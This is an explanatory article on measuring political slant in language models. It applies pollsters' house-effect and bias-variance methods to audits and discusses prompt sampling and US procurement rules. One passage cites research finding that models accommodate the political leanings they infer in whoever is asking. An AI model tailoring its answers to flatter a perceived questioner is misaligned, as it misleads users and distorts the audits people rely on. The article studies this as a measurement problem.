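# Separating directional slant from random error in political-bias audits of language models

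## What an audit score contains

A political-bias audit tests whether a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok) favours one political side in its answers. The auditor asks the model a set of political questions, scores each answer (negative if it leans left, positive if it leans right) and averages the scores. Some auditors use a ready-made questionnaire such as the Political Compass Test (PCT), which has 62 statements to agree or disagree with. Others borrow items from opinion surveys or write their own scenarios.

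An average score left of zero may mean that the model leans left. It could also be due to chance, if the auditor's sample of questions or answers happened to fall to the left, or to the test itself, if it pushes scores left whichever model takes it.

*PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) put eight models through 20 role-play scenarios on subjects such as unionising at work, and had three language models judge the answers on a scale from -100 to +100. The paper counts left as positive, but the signs are reversed here so that left is negative. GPT averaged -29.1, Claude -24.8 and Grok +7.8. Seven of the eight models leaned left by margins that chance would almost never produce. Grok's scores varied across scenarios with a standard deviation of 30.8, and dividing that by the square root of 20 gives a standard error of 6.9. The standard error is the typical distance between the average in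 an audit and the average over an unlimited supply of similar scenarios. A model with no lean would average at least 7.8 points from zero, in either direction, about 27% of the time, so the audit does not establish that Grok leans right.

An audit score may also include the judges' own error. The judges in Khetan and Khetan also scored a response written to be politically balanced, and gave it -15.5 on average. That is over half of GPT's score and twice the size of Grok's. Subtracting it from every score moves GPT to about -14 and Grok to +23, which is more than three standard errors from zero. This correction is too crude to rely on. It rests on a single control response, which may not have been as balanced as intended, and the judges did not shift every response left equally, since they placed a right-wing control further from zero (+62.3) than a left-wing one (-50.1). But scoring more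 scenarios with the same judges would not remove whatever part of the -15.5 is their own error.

### Slant, noise and the reference point

*Slant* is the average signed distance of a model's answers from a stated reference point, over a stated population of prompts. The *reference point* is whatever position the auditor treats as zero, such as the midpoint of a scale, the average opinion of some population, or equal treatment of two sides. *Noise* is variation in the score that has no consistent direction and shrinks as the auditor averages more independent observations.

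*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) avoids the term "bias" because in statistics it means a difference between an estimate and the truth, and political neutrality has no agreed definition that could serve as the truth. The paper compares models with people instead. In the study, 43 models voted on 1,221 bills from the US Congress, ruled on 1,749 Supreme Court cases and answered 46 policy questions from a survey of 60,000 voters. Most models look moderate on the main party dimension when compared with legislators, but all of them fall on the Democratic side when compared with voters, and even the most conservative models are close to the average voter who identifies as a weak Democrat.

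The comparison group, the questions and the role assigned by the prompt (a member of Congress in one case, a voter in the other) all changed between the two results, so the difference cannot be attributed to the comparison group alone. The results do not contradict each other, because they measure slants of different things.

The mix of topics can affect the score just as much. Aldahoul and colleagues found that Mistral Large gave liberal answers on healthcare, immigration and abortion but strongly conservative ones on policing. A questionnaire heavy on policing would show less of a left slant than one heavy on healthcare, or perhaps even a right slant, and each result would be correct for its own questions. They describe a model as having "a family of conditional response distributions" and no single underlying ideology, so an auditor has to say which prompts the average covers.

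### Two models with the same error

Slant and noise combine in a simple way. Let $X$ be the score of one answer, $\mu$ its average over the prompt population, and $r$ the reference point. The mean squared error, meaning the average squared distance of the answers from the reference point, is

$$E[(X-r)^2] = (\mu-r)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(X)$$

or in words, slant squared plus variance. To see why, write $X-r$ as $(\mu-r)+(X-\mu)$ and square it. The cross term $2(\mu-r)(X-\mu)$ averages to zero, because $X-\mu$ does.

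Two hypothetical models can have the same mean squared error even though only one has a directional slant. Model A has a slant of -3 and a standard deviation of 4, so its mean squared error is 9 + 16 = 25. Model B has a slant of 0 and a standard deviation of 5, so its mean squared error is 0 + 25 = 25. An auditor who records how far each answer strays from zero, but not in which direction, cannot tell the models apart.

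Single answers don't help much either. If the scores follow a bell curve, A still produces a right-of-zero answer about 23% of the time. Averaging over 100 independent prompts distinguishes A from B because it divides the variance by 100 but leaves the slant unchanged. A's mean squared error falls to 9.16 and B's to 0.25.

B's score of zero means only that B has no net lean over these prompts. B could still give strongly left answers on some topics and strongly right answers on others, a pattern that Aldahoul and colleagues report in many models with moderate overall positions. A model that picked options at random would also average out near the centre. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Navigating the digital spectrum* about small models with PCT scores near the origin.

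### Why the same prompt gives different answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. Suppose an auditor asks for a one-word answer on raising the minimum wage, and the model gives "support" a probability of 70% and "oppose" 30%. Ten runs (a run is one answer generated from one exact prompt) will produce roughly seven "support" answers and three "oppose" answers. A single run produces only one word, so the auditor can't see how likely the other answer was. In a longer answer, an early draw also changes the probabilities of everything that follows, so two runs can make different arguments.

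Debevc and colleagues reconstructed the Political Compass Test's unpublished scoring formula by submitting 372 random sets of answers to the website. Under their reconstruction, completely random answers produce economic scores with a variance of 3.91, which is a standard deviation of about 2 points on a scale from -10 to +10. A respondent who ignores the statements could therefore easily score -2 in a single sitting.

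Auditors can reduce the randomness by lowering a setting called temperature. At zero, the software picks the most likely token every time. Aldahoul and colleagues used that setting and found very consistent answers, though they noted that it does not guarantee identical ones. If a model is split 51 to 49 between "support" and "oppose", a trivial rewording can also flip the answer recorded at temperature zero. Debevc and colleagues avoided sampling by computing the expected score directly from the model's probabilities for the four answer options.

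### Errors that average out and errors that do not

Removing the randomness of the draw still leaves the wording, language and format of the prompt. Debevc and colleagues ran eight open models through 300 configurations of the PCT that varied these features, and split the variance of the score in two:

$$\mathrm{Var}(C) = E_s[\mathrm{Var}(C \mid s)] + \mathrm{Var}_s(E[C \mid s])$$

Here $C$ is the score on one axis and $s$ is the configuration. The first term is the variation that remains when the prompt stays fixed, which averages out over more runs. The second term is the variation between prompts, which repeated runs of the same prompt do not reduce.

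Suppose that 12 of model A's variance of 16 comes from differences between prompts and 4 from differences between runs. An auditor with a budget of 100 answers could run one prompt 100 times. The answers would cluster tightly, and a calculation that ignored the variance between prompts would give a standard error of 0.2. The true figure is the square root of 12 + 4/100, or about 3.5, and roughly one prompt in five would put this left-leaning model to the right of zero. Running 100 different prompts once each would reduce the standard error to 0.4.

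Asking different questions averages out a source of variation only if the questions differ in that respect. A hundred paraphrases of a question about gun control will average out the effect of wording but not the effect of topic, which requires questions on more topics.

Other errors push every observation in the same direction, so they never average out. Suppose the grader, the person or model that scores the answers, marks everything 2 points too far left. Model B has no slant, but over 100 prompts its average will be around -2 with a standard error of 0.5, which looks like a clear left lean. With 10,000 prompts the standard error falls to 0.05 but the average stays around -2, so the auditor becomes far more certain of the same wrong answer.

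Graders are one of several sources of such errors. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) lists three things that a score from a single prompt combines: the model's baseline disposition, its accommodation to the kind of person it infers is asking, and the political direction of the question pool. The PCT illustrates the third. It has more statements where agreement counts as right-wing than where it counts as left-wing, so a model that tends to agree with statements will score further right every time it takes the test. Most models still score left on the PCT, so this error cannot explain their lean and, if anything, hides some of it.

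Whether an error is permanent can depend on what the auditor varies. Aldahoul and colleagues tested a base version of Mistral Nemo, which lacks the training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. On every item, it chose whichever of "support" and "oppose" was listed first. Testing both orders exposed this fault, but more runs or topics with one fixed order would not have.

The main difficulty in reading an audit is that slant and a repeated error both remain after averaging, so an auditor cannot separate them by collecting more of the same data. The auditor has to change something, such as the option order, the grader, or who appears to be asking, or bring in an outside comparison. Pollsters have the same problem with house effects, the consistent tendency of one polling firm to report higher figures for one side than other firms do.

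### Neutrality requirements in US government contracts

In the United States, federal contracts can now depend on such measurements. Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), limits agencies to models developed under two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". The neutrality principle bars developers from intentionally encoding partisan judgments in a model's outputs unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. A vendor that loses a contract for noncompliance pays the decommissioning costs. The implementing guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), gave agencies until March 11, 2026 to update their procurement policies. It lapses after two years unless the White House budget office extends it. Agencies may ask vendors for the methods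 and results of the vendors' own bias evaluations, which Hickok (2026) criticised as self-evaluation. Neither document sets a numerical test or defines a zero point. Agencies have since applied the order differently. A Pentagon memo of October 20, 2026 calls compliance mandatory and supplies template contract language (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). The General Services Administration (GSA) issued a contract clause effective October 19, pending formal rulemaking, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) found that the clause had mostly dropped the phrase "unbiased AI principles", which EPIC (2026) and three other advocacy groups had called ill-defined. But the clause still lets the government run automated assessments for bias and "unsolicited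 ideological content", and suspend use of a model at any time.

An agency that ran such an assessment on model B with the faulty grader could suspend a model that has no lean. The GSA clause also requires contractors to report, within seven calendar days, any material change that materially increases output bias. If the vendor of model A tests it on 20 prompts before an update and 20 fresh ones afterwards, the standard error of the difference is about 1.3 points. A measured shift of one point to the left could therefore easily be due to chance, and a real shift of that size could easily be missed. Even an accurate measurement of slant would not settle the executive order's test of intention, because a score computed from a model's outputs cannot show whether its developer intended the slant.

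## How pollsters' house effects are estimated, and what carries over to models

Polling firms that survey the same electorate in the same week often publish different figures, and chance explains only part of the gap. The firms also differ in how they reach people, word and order their questions, and weight the answers to make the sample resemble the electorate. A firm usually keeps the same procedures from one poll to the next, so its figures tend to miss in the same direction. Political scientists can measure these house effects because an election eventually provides the true figure. Auditors of language models can borrow much of the method, but they have no equivalent of an election result to compare their measurements against.

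### Why the polls alone cannot fix the level

The usual approach treats each published poll as a sum of three parts:

$$y_i = \alpha_t + \delta_j + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $y_i$ is the level of support that poll $i$ reports, $\alpha_t$ is the true level on the day of the interviews, $\delta_j$ is the house effect of firm $j$, and $\varepsilon_i$ is sampling error, which depends on who happened to be in the sample. For a random sample of $n$ people, the standard error is $\sqrt{y(1-y)/n}$, or about 1.6 percentage points for a poll of 1,000 people that finds 50% support. There is no such formula for the house effect, so the analyst has to estimate it from the polls.

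Combining polls reduces sampling error. In *Pooling the Polls Over an Election Campaign*, Jackman (2005) gives the example of one firm that finds 53% support in 1,400 interviews and another that finds 50% in 2,500. Weighting each poll by its precision (one divided by its squared standard error) gives a pooled estimate of 51.1%, with a margin of error of 1.5 points, compared with 2.6 and 2.0 for the separate polls. But if both firms lean the same way, the pooled estimate will still be biased in that direction.

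Now suppose that the 3-point gap between those two polls is entirely due to house effects. If true support is 50%, the house effects are +3 and 0. If it is 51.5%, they are +1.5 and -1.5, and if it is 55%, they are -2 and -5. All of these solutions fit the polls perfectly. In general, an analyst can add any constant $c$ to true support on every day, subtract it from every house effect, and predict exactly the same polls:

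$$(\alpha_t + c) + (\delta_j - c) = \alpha_t + \delta_j$$

More polls don't help determine the overall level, because the same constant cancels out of every new one. The analyst can use the polls to estimate gaps between firms and changes over time, but has to set the overall level by adding a constraint.

One common constraint is that the house effects sum to zero, which amounts to assuming that the firms are right on average. It requires only the polls, so an analyst can use it at any time. The other is to set true support on election day equal to the actual result, which is possible only after the election. A post on an Australian polling blog, *Where to locate the Bayesian analysis* (2015), lists a third option, fixing the house effect of one or more trusted firms at zero or another known value. Changing the constraint shifts every house effect by the same amount and leaves the gaps between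 firms essentially unchanged.

### The Australian election of 2004

Jackman used 66 polls, covering more than 72,000 interviews, that five firms published between mid-June 2004 and the Australian election on October 9. He estimated support for the Coalition, the main conservative bloc, after minor-party votes were redistributed between the two main sides. The polls ranged from 42% to 54%, a wider spread than the results of all 22 elections from 1949 to 2001. Differences between firms accounted for 41% of the variance.

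Opinion could also have moved during those months, and a firm that polled mostly in July might differ from one that polled mostly in September for that reason alone. Jackman therefore treated true support as a random walk, in which each day's level is the previous day's plus a small random shock:

$$\alpha_t \sim N(\alpha_{t-1}, \omega^2)$$

The shock has a standard deviation of $\omega$, which Jackman estimated from the polls but capped at 1 point a day. Because support on one day is close to support on the next, a poll on Monday is also evidence about Tuesday and, more weakly, about Friday. This let Jackman estimate support on each of 114 days from only 66 polls.

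Jackman then fixed the last day at the actual result, 52.74%. Newspoll's final poll had put the Coalition at 50%, about 2.7 points too low, and the firm's estimated house effect is close to that error. The table gives the estimates in percentage points, with negative values for firms that understated the Coalition. The last column subtracts the average of the five estimates, nearly -3, from each of them to show what the sum-to-zero constraint would give.

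| Firm | Interviews | Tied to the election result | Summing to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANU/ninemsn | Online, self-selected | -5.7 | -2.8 |
| Roy Morgan | Mostly face to face | -4.9 | -2.0 |
| Newspoll | Phone | -2.9 | 0.0 |
| ACNielsen | Phone | -1.1 | +1.8 |
| Galaxy | Phone | +0.1 | +3.0 |

Galaxy was almost exactly right and the ANU/ninemsn poll was almost 6 points off. Under the sum-to-zero constraint, Galaxy and ANU/ninemsn look about equally biased in opposite directions, while Newspoll looks unbiased. In a version of the paper written before the election, Jackman assumed that the polls were collectively unbiased, but concluded afterwards that the data did not support this. The 95% interval for the average house effect runs from -4.3 to -1.2, so the average bias is unlikely to be due to chance.

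A firm's house effect also depends on what the poll measures. On first-preference votes, before any redistribution, Newspoll's house effect was only -1.4 and no longer distinguishable from zero. The firms estimated where minor-party votes would end up in different ways, and this seems to have added to their errors. The size of a house effect also does not identify its cause. The ANU/ninemsn poll was the only one conducted online and the only one with self-selected respondents, so either feature could be responsible for its house effect of -5.7.

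Jackman suggested using these estimates to correct the same firms' polls at the next election. Forecasters now make such corrections routinely. *Which polls are biased toward Harris or Trump?* (2024) reports that, in the 2024 US presidential race, one forecasting model adjusted a Rasmussen poll from a 1-point Republican lead to a 2-point Democratic lead. It left a New York Times/Siena poll with the same original result almost unchanged. The correction's accuracy depends on the firm still leaning the way it used to. Jackman checked with all five firms that they had not changed their procedures during the campaign.

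### Errors that pollsters share

The average of the five Australian house effects is an example of *common bias*, an error that all the firms share. In *Campaign trial heats as election forecasts*, Pickup and Johnston (2008) used polls of the 2004 US presidential election to compare ways of estimating common bias separately from the biases of individual firms. One election gives only one value of the common bias, so an analyst needs many elections to find out how large it tends to be.

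In *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls*, Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues (2018) compared 4,221 polls with the results of 608 US state-level races for president, senator and governor between 1998 and 2014. All the polls were from the last three weeks of the campaigns. Their root-mean-square error was about 3.5 points, roughly twice what most of the stated margins of error implied. The 95% intervals calculated from sample size alone contained the result for only 73% of Senate polls, 74% of polls for governor and 88% of presidential polls.

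They then split the error in each race into a bias shared by all the polls of that race and a variance that covers everything else. Ignoring direction, the shared bias averaged 2.1 points in Senate races, 2.3 in races for governor and 1.2 in presidential races. But the errors across all races centred on roughly zero, because the polls overestimated support for Republicans in some races and Democrats in others. An analyst who averaged the signed errors across all races would therefore find almost no bias, even though the polls of a typical Senate race shared an error of about 2 points.

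Shirani-Mehr and colleagues tested whether very noisy but unbiased polls could produce the same pattern. They simulated polls with no bias and twice the usual sampling variance, and the averages of these polls still stayed closer to the election results than the real averages did, especially in races for senator and governor. When they ran their method on simulated polls with no bias and ordinary sampling variance, it estimated an average bias of only 0.2 points.

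Polling firms may miss in the same direction because they have trouble reaching the same kinds of people, use similar rules to guess who will vote, and correct for non-response in similar ways. An unexpected surge in turnout among one group would then skew all their estimates the same way.

Averaging more polls does nothing about this. A textbook chapter on polling averages, *Hierarchical Models*, adds a common bias $b$ to the house-effect equation, so that the firms' house effects scatter around $b$ and not around zero. The standard error of an average of $n$ firms, with one poll each, then becomes

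$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{s^2}{n} + \sigma_b^2}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the firms' figures and $\sigma_b$ is the typical size of the common bias. Suppose that 20 firms' figures have a standard deviation of 2.5 points. Without common bias the standard error of their average is about 0.6. With a $\sigma_b$ of 3 points, the value that the chapter uses for the gap between two candidates, it is about 3.1, and even a thousand firms could not bring it below 3.

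In the chapter's reconstruction of the 2016 US election, allowing for common bias lowers Hillary Clinton's chance of winning the popular vote from nearly 100% to 80%. In its simulation of the electoral college, the chance of winning rises from 0.3% to 24% for Donald Trump, who won the election.

Later work suggests that Shirani-Mehr and colleagues somewhat overestimated the common bias. Their method assumes that opinion changes in a straight line over the last three weeks of a campaign, so it counts any other late shift as polling error. Tierney and Volfovsky (2024), in *Bias and excess variance in election polling*, replaced the straight line with a random walk that ends at the election result, much as Jackman had done. They applied both methods to presidential races from 2004 to 2020 and Senate races from 1992 to 2020. The straight-line method overstated the size of the bias by about 10%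 in presidential races and 25% in Senate races, and also overstated the extra variance. As a rough estimate, correcting for this would lower the Senate figure from 2.1 points to about 1.7.

The straight-line method can even get the direction of the bias wrong. In Pennsylvania in 2008, many early polls were very favourable to the Republican, so including them should, if anything, make the polls look too Republican. But the line had to slope steeply to fit the early polls and was too low for the Republican by election day, which made the polls appear to have overstated support for the Democrat. In 30% of presidential contests, the straight-line estimate of which candidate the polls had favoured changed depending on how many days of polling the analyst included. With the random walk, this still happened in 17% of contests. Even with the new method, Tierney and Volfovsky found a common bias in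 the polls, which overstated Democratic support by about 2 points in the presidential elections of 2016 and 2020.

German polls show that differences between firms can reveal little about the error they share. In *Bias and Variance in Multiparty Election Polls*, Selb, Chen and colleagues (2023) analysed 5,240 national polls covering eight elections from 1994 to 2021, and estimated the firms' house effects separately from the bias they shared. The average bias on election day was about 1.5 points per party, ranging from 0.9 for the Greens to 3.2 for the Christian Democrats. House effects were weak by comparison. In 2005 all of the firms greatly overestimated the Christian Democrats, so a reader comparing the firms would have found reassuring agreement. Selb and colleagues suggest that the firms used similar methods or "herded", meaning they adjusted their figures towards each other's.

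House effects were much larger in Italy. De Stefano, Pauli and Torelli (2022), in *Preelectoral Polls Variability*, studied the elections of 2006, 2008 and 2013 and found that differences between firms contributed at least as much variation as the random error within each firm. Because they chose not to use the election results in their estimates, the trend in their equation is true support plus an unknown bias common to all pollsters, and they expected a pooled prediction from it to be biased. House effects and prediction errors were both largest in 2013. Firms can therefore be badly wrong whether they disagree, as in Italy in 2013, or agree, as in Germany in 2005.

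### Partial pooling

A house effect estimated from two polls is less reliable than one estimated from twenty, and the same is true of a language model's lean estimated from a short test. Statisticians deal with this by *partial pooling*, which moves each estimate towards the group average and moves the noisiest estimates furthest. Suppose that the true leans of a group of models vary around their average with a standard deviation of $\tau$, and that an auditor has measured one model's distance from that average with a standard error of SE. The share of the measured distance that the auditor should keep is

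$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \mathrm{SE}^2}$$

If $\tau$ is 4 and the standard error is 3, the measurement's weight is 16/25, or 64%, and a raw lean of -5 shrinks to -3.2. This is the same precision weighting that Jackman used for two polls, with the group average in place of the second poll. The measurement has a precision of 1/9 and the group average a precision of 1/16. If the auditor runs four times as many independent prompts, the standard error falls to 1.5, the measurement's weight rises to 88%, and the same raw lean shrinks only to -4.4.

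Scores are shrunk because a model with an extreme score probably has both a real lean and some random error in the same direction. An auditor who ranks thirty models on a short test and reports the raw scores will tend to exaggerate how far the top and bottom models are from the rest.

The auditor usually has to estimate $\tau$ too. The variance of the measured scores is roughly $\tau^2 + \mathrm{SE}^2$, so if the scores have a standard deviation of 5 and each has a standard error of 3, $\tau^2$ is about 25 - 9 = 16. With only four or five models, this estimate is very rough, so the amount of shrinkage is uncertain.

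A small house effect estimated with pooling can mean either that the firm leans little or that there is too little data. De Stefano and colleagues point out that the estimate for the polling firm Ipsos in 2006 may have been small partly because Ipsos had published few polls. Tecnè had the smallest estimated house effect in 2013 despite publishing two to four times as many polls as the other firms. Its small estimate is therefore much better evidence that its figures were close to the average.

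Partial pooling also pulls estimates towards the group average rather than towards neutrality. Suppose the average model scores -10 and one model scores -5, which is 5 points to the right of the average. Pooling shrinks that gap to 3.2 points, so the model's pooled score is -6.8, further from zero than its raw score. This is reasonable if the raw score was partly luck and the model really resembles the others, but an auditor who described the adjustment as "removing noise" without mentioning the group average would mislead readers.

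### From polling firms to language models

In an audit, the language model takes the place of the polling firm, a batch of prompts takes the place of a poll, and a topic takes the place of a race. The score of model $m$ on topic $k$ is then

$$y_{mk} = \theta_k + \delta_m + \varepsilon_{mk}$$

where $\theta_k$ is the part of the score that all the models have in common on that topic, $\delta_m$ is the model's house effect, and $\varepsilon_{mk}$ is noise from the particular prompts and runs. Pollsters want to remove the house effects to get at public opinion. For the auditor, the house effects are the main interest.

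Unlike pollsters, auditors can give every model the same prompts on the same day, so they don't need a random walk to make the scores comparable. If the prompts on policing push every model's score 6 points to the right, those 6 points become part of $\theta_k$ and cancel when the auditor subtracts one model's score from another's. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues note that a constant bias also cancels when an analyst tracks movement in a candidate's support. Likewise, an auditor who tests a model before and after an update, with the same prompts and grader, can measure the change without knowing where zero is, provided the errors affect both versions equally.

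Some of the pollsters' difficulties also carry over. Developers can change a model far more often than polling firms change their methods, so an estimated house effect applies only to the version tested. A single $\delta_m$ can also hide differences between topics. Aldahoul and colleagues found Mistral Large to be liberal on healthcare but strongly conservative on policing, and a single estimate would fall somewhere in between.

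Whether such differences count as slant or variance depends partly on how the auditor sets up the analysis. In their study of polls, Shirani-Mehr and colleagues did not estimate house effects separately, so each firm's consistent lean became part of the variance, and they acknowledge that bias and variance cannot be perfectly separated. Similarly, Mistral Large's conservatism on policing counts as variation around the overall score if an auditor reports only that score, but as slant if the auditor reports each topic separately.

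The choice of constraint matters more than any of this. Suppose four models score -12, -10, -8 and +2 on an audit whose zero comes from an outside reference point. Their average is -7, so if the auditor makes the house effects sum to zero, the house effects become -5, -3, -1 and +9. The model that scored +2 is closest to the outside zero but now looks the most slanted, while the one that scored -8 looks almost neutral.

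The result also depends on which models the auditor includes. Adding three more models that score -10 moves the average to about -8.3 and the last model's house effect from +9 to +10.3, although its answers have not changed. In Khetan and Khetan's audit, seven of the eight models leaned left, so a sum-to-zero constraint would move Grok further right than its measured +7.8.

The gap between two models is the same under any choice of constraint. In the invented example, the model at +2 is 10 points to the right of the model at -8 wherever the auditor places zero. The audit can support a claim about that gap if its errors affect both models equally, but a claim that either model is biased requires some justification for where zero is placed.

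### No election for a chatbot

Jackman could correct the sum-to-zero figures using the election result, in which the Coalition won 52.74% of the vote. No similar event reveals a chatbot's correct political score. The nearest substitute may be a record of what politicians did. Chen and Elderson Nosti (2026) compare models' predicted votes with real parliamentary votes in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*. This comparison can show which parties a model resembles, but an auditor would still have to decide which position among the parties counts as zero.

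Without an outside reference point, $\theta_k$ includes both errors in the questions or grading that affect every model and any slant that all the models share. In polling, the common part is always error, because the right answer is known from the election result, but in an audit it may be a real slant. Comparing the models with each other can't distinguish the two, because a grader who marks every model 7 points too far left and a group of models that really average -7 would produce the same scores.

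Polling gives no guarantee that zero slant lies between the most left-leaning and the most right-leaning model. In discussing polls of a race involving Barack Obama, the election-forecasting site Votamatic named Rasmussen as one of the two firms with the largest house effects, at opposite ends of the range. It acknowledged that even Rasmussen could be biased towards Obama without anybody being able to tell. In Australia in 2004, the true figure was at the edge of the range: four of the five firms were below it, and Galaxy almost matched it.

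Shared errors may be a greater problem for language models than for pollsters, because developers train their models on much of the same text. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) cites a comparison of 24 models in which most of the conversational ones gave left-of-centre answers, and describes models as encoding political regularities from their training data. If the lean comes from that data, the 24 models are not 24 independent pieces of evidence about where the political centre lies.

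A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that an auditor uses the average of 24 models as zero, that each model's slant typically differs from an outside zero by 4 points, and that the slants of any two models have a correlation of $\rho$. The variance of the average is

$$16\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{24}\right)$$

If the slants were independent, $\rho$ would be 0 and the average would typically be about 0.8 points from the outside zero. With a correlation of 0.5, it would typically be 2.9 points away, about the same as if the auditor had averaged only two independent models. The correlation of 0.5 is invented, and the auditor could not estimate the real one from a single set of scores, just as pollsters cannot estimate the typical size of common bias from one election.

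Including closely related models makes this worse. If five of the 24 are versions of one developer's model, they pull the average towards that developer's slant, and partial pooling then pulls the other models' estimates the same way. Keeping only one version from each developer would reduce that problem but would not remove a slant that the developers' models share.

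## Choosing which prompts to ask

Each model's slant and the gap between two models can vary with the set of prompts, even when every model answers the same ones. An audit's result therefore applies only to the population of prompts the auditor sampled from, which might be everything people ask chatbots about politics, only requests for voting advice, or only the statements of the PCT.

The standard error covers only prompts that the auditor's method could have produced. If that method could never produce a request for a speech, the standard error does not apply to speeches the model writes.

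### Where auditors get their prompts

Questionnaires are the easiest source to use, and they let an auditor compare a model's answers with those of people who took the same survey. But few users ask a chatbot to choose between "agree" and "strongly agree", and a model's answers to such questions may not match its behaviour elsewhere. In *invisible coalition partner*, Barmettler (2026) found that 66 models leaned centre-left on abstract questionnaires but not in concrete decisions on Swiss referendums. Some of the votes had little to do with politics. Grok and Mistral voted No on 83-94% of the proposals whatever their political direction, and Mistral's approval rate was 17% in German and 82% in Romansh.

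Researchers can also write their own questions, which are closer to how people talk to chatbots. But the writer's idea of what the left and the right believe may then become part of the measurement. Asking outsiders for questions reduces that risk a little. In a study that Stanford GSB describes, researchers asked 24 models 30 political questions, some of which survey respondents had suggested.

Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) built *IssueBench* from prompts that users had typed. They collected 1.77 million opening prompts from five public datasets of chatbot conversations, removed non-English text, coding requests and other irrelevant material, and used GPT-4 to select the 32,100 prompts that touched on political issues. They then grouped similar prompts and extracted 212 issues from the groups. Annotators took 8,700 of the political prompts that asked for help with writing and replaced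 the issue in each with a blank, keeping the original spelling. This produced 3,916 different templates. Combining every template with a neutral, a positive and a negative version of every issue gives 2.49 million prompts.

Each template is realistic, but some combinations may not be, such as a chaotic rap about cryptocurrency regulation. The method also doesn't reflect how often users raise each issue, because every issue gets the same number of test prompts even though the groups ranged from 15 to 540 prompts.

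In a follow-up, *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, Lim and Röttger (2026) kept 100 of the templates but took 60 new issues from US and Chinese news, and wrote every prompt in both English and Chinese. On issues concerning China, Qwen-3 wrote more negative texts than positive ones in English (27% against 13%) but more positive than negative ones in Chinese (39% against 11%). DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini reversed in the same way, while Llama-3.3 was negative on balance in both languages. An English-only audit would therefore get the direction of slant on these issues wrong for Chinese-speaking users of three of the four models.

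The most direct source is production traffic, the prompts that users currently send to a model. Outside auditors rarely have access to it, and most of it is not political. Röttger and colleagues kept only about 2% of their initial prompts after filtering for political content. At that rate, a random sample of 10,000 would contain about 200 political prompts. Production traffic also makes models harder to compare, because each model has its own users. If Grok's users are more conservative than Claude's, auditing each model on its own traffic would mix differences between the models with differences between their users.

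A field audit can capture some of the conditions of ordinary use. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) had 160 American users ask ChatGPT a fixed set of election questions from their own accounts in the last days before the November midterms. The researchers chose the questions, but the accounts and their stored histories were real.

### A broad audit of Swedish politics

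Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, used IssueBench templates to test six models before the Swedish election of September 2026. They took 97 policy proposals from three popular websites that match voters to parties, and added 10 statements. They also translated 77 writing tasks into Swedish, including policy briefs, speeches and social media captions. Framing each issue in three ways gave 24,717 prompts per model and 148,302 texts in total. Gemini 2.5 Flash sorted the texts into categories from "only pro" (+2) to "only con" (-2), with balanced texts at zero. The sign shows whether a text favors or opposes the proposal, not whether it leans left or right.

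With neutral framing, GPT wrote mostly balanced texts on 77 of the 107 issues, while Grok wrote mostly one-sided support on 50. No model wrote mostly against any proposal. The prompts' wording may explain part of this, because the paper's example of a neutral prompt is a request for an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, which invites the case in favour.

An auditor can separate a habit of agreeing from a political lean by asking about both progressive and conservative proposals, as Grok's answers on gender show. On introducing a third legal gender, a progressive proposal, Grok averaged -0.46 and the other models averaged +0.83. On repealing the Gender Recognition Act, a conservative proposal, Grok averaged +1.92 and the others averaged +0.79. A general tendency to agree cannot explain why Grok was more conservative than the other models on both proposals.

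The comparison with parties was less conclusive. The Social Democrats were closest to all six models, but none of the differences between parties remained significant after Bruinsma and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons. Their distance measure also depends on how cautious a model is, not only on which side it takes. The parties' positions are coded as 1 or 2 points for or against each proposal and never as zero, so a model that always wrote a perfectly balanced text would be closest to whichever party held the mildest positions. This could partly explain why GPT was closest to the Social Democrats.

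Bruinsma and colleagues chose the 77 tasks by judgement, so the results may not hold for the mix of requests Swedish voters make. They also sent each prompt on its own, but *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (Chalmers University of Technology, 2026) notes that real users often ask within a continuing conversation.

### Why topics matter more than answers

Nearly 150,000 texts were not enough to establish which party a model is closest to, because the party comparison uses only 97 issues. Extra texts on the same issues do not average out the differences between issues.

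Survey statisticians measure the resulting loss of precision with the *design effect*. Suppose an auditor collects $n$ answers, with $m$ prompts on each topic. Every answer has variance $\sigma^2$, and two answers on the same topic have correlation $\rho$. The variance of one topic's average is then

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{m}\left[1+(m-1)\rho\right]$$

because each answer contributes its own variance and each pair of answers contributes a shared part. Averaging over $n/m$ independent topics replaces the $m$ in the denominator with $n$. The result is the variance that the auditor would get from a smaller number of fully independent answers, the effective sample size:

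$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

If an audit asks 500 prompts, with five on each topic, and $\rho$ is 0.5, the effective sample size is 500/3, or about 167. An auditor who treated the 500 answers as independent would report a standard error about 42% too small. If the 500 prompts covered only five topics, with 100 on each, the effective size would be about 10. If every prompt covered a different topic, it would be 500.

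Adding prompts to existing topics soon stops helping. As $m$ grows, the effective size approaches the number of topics divided by $\rho$, so 100 topics with a $\rho$ of 0.5 can never provide more information than 200 independent answers. In the Swedish audit, the neutral framing produced up to 8,239 texts per model. If $\rho$ were 0.5, those texts would provide about as much information as 211 independent ones.

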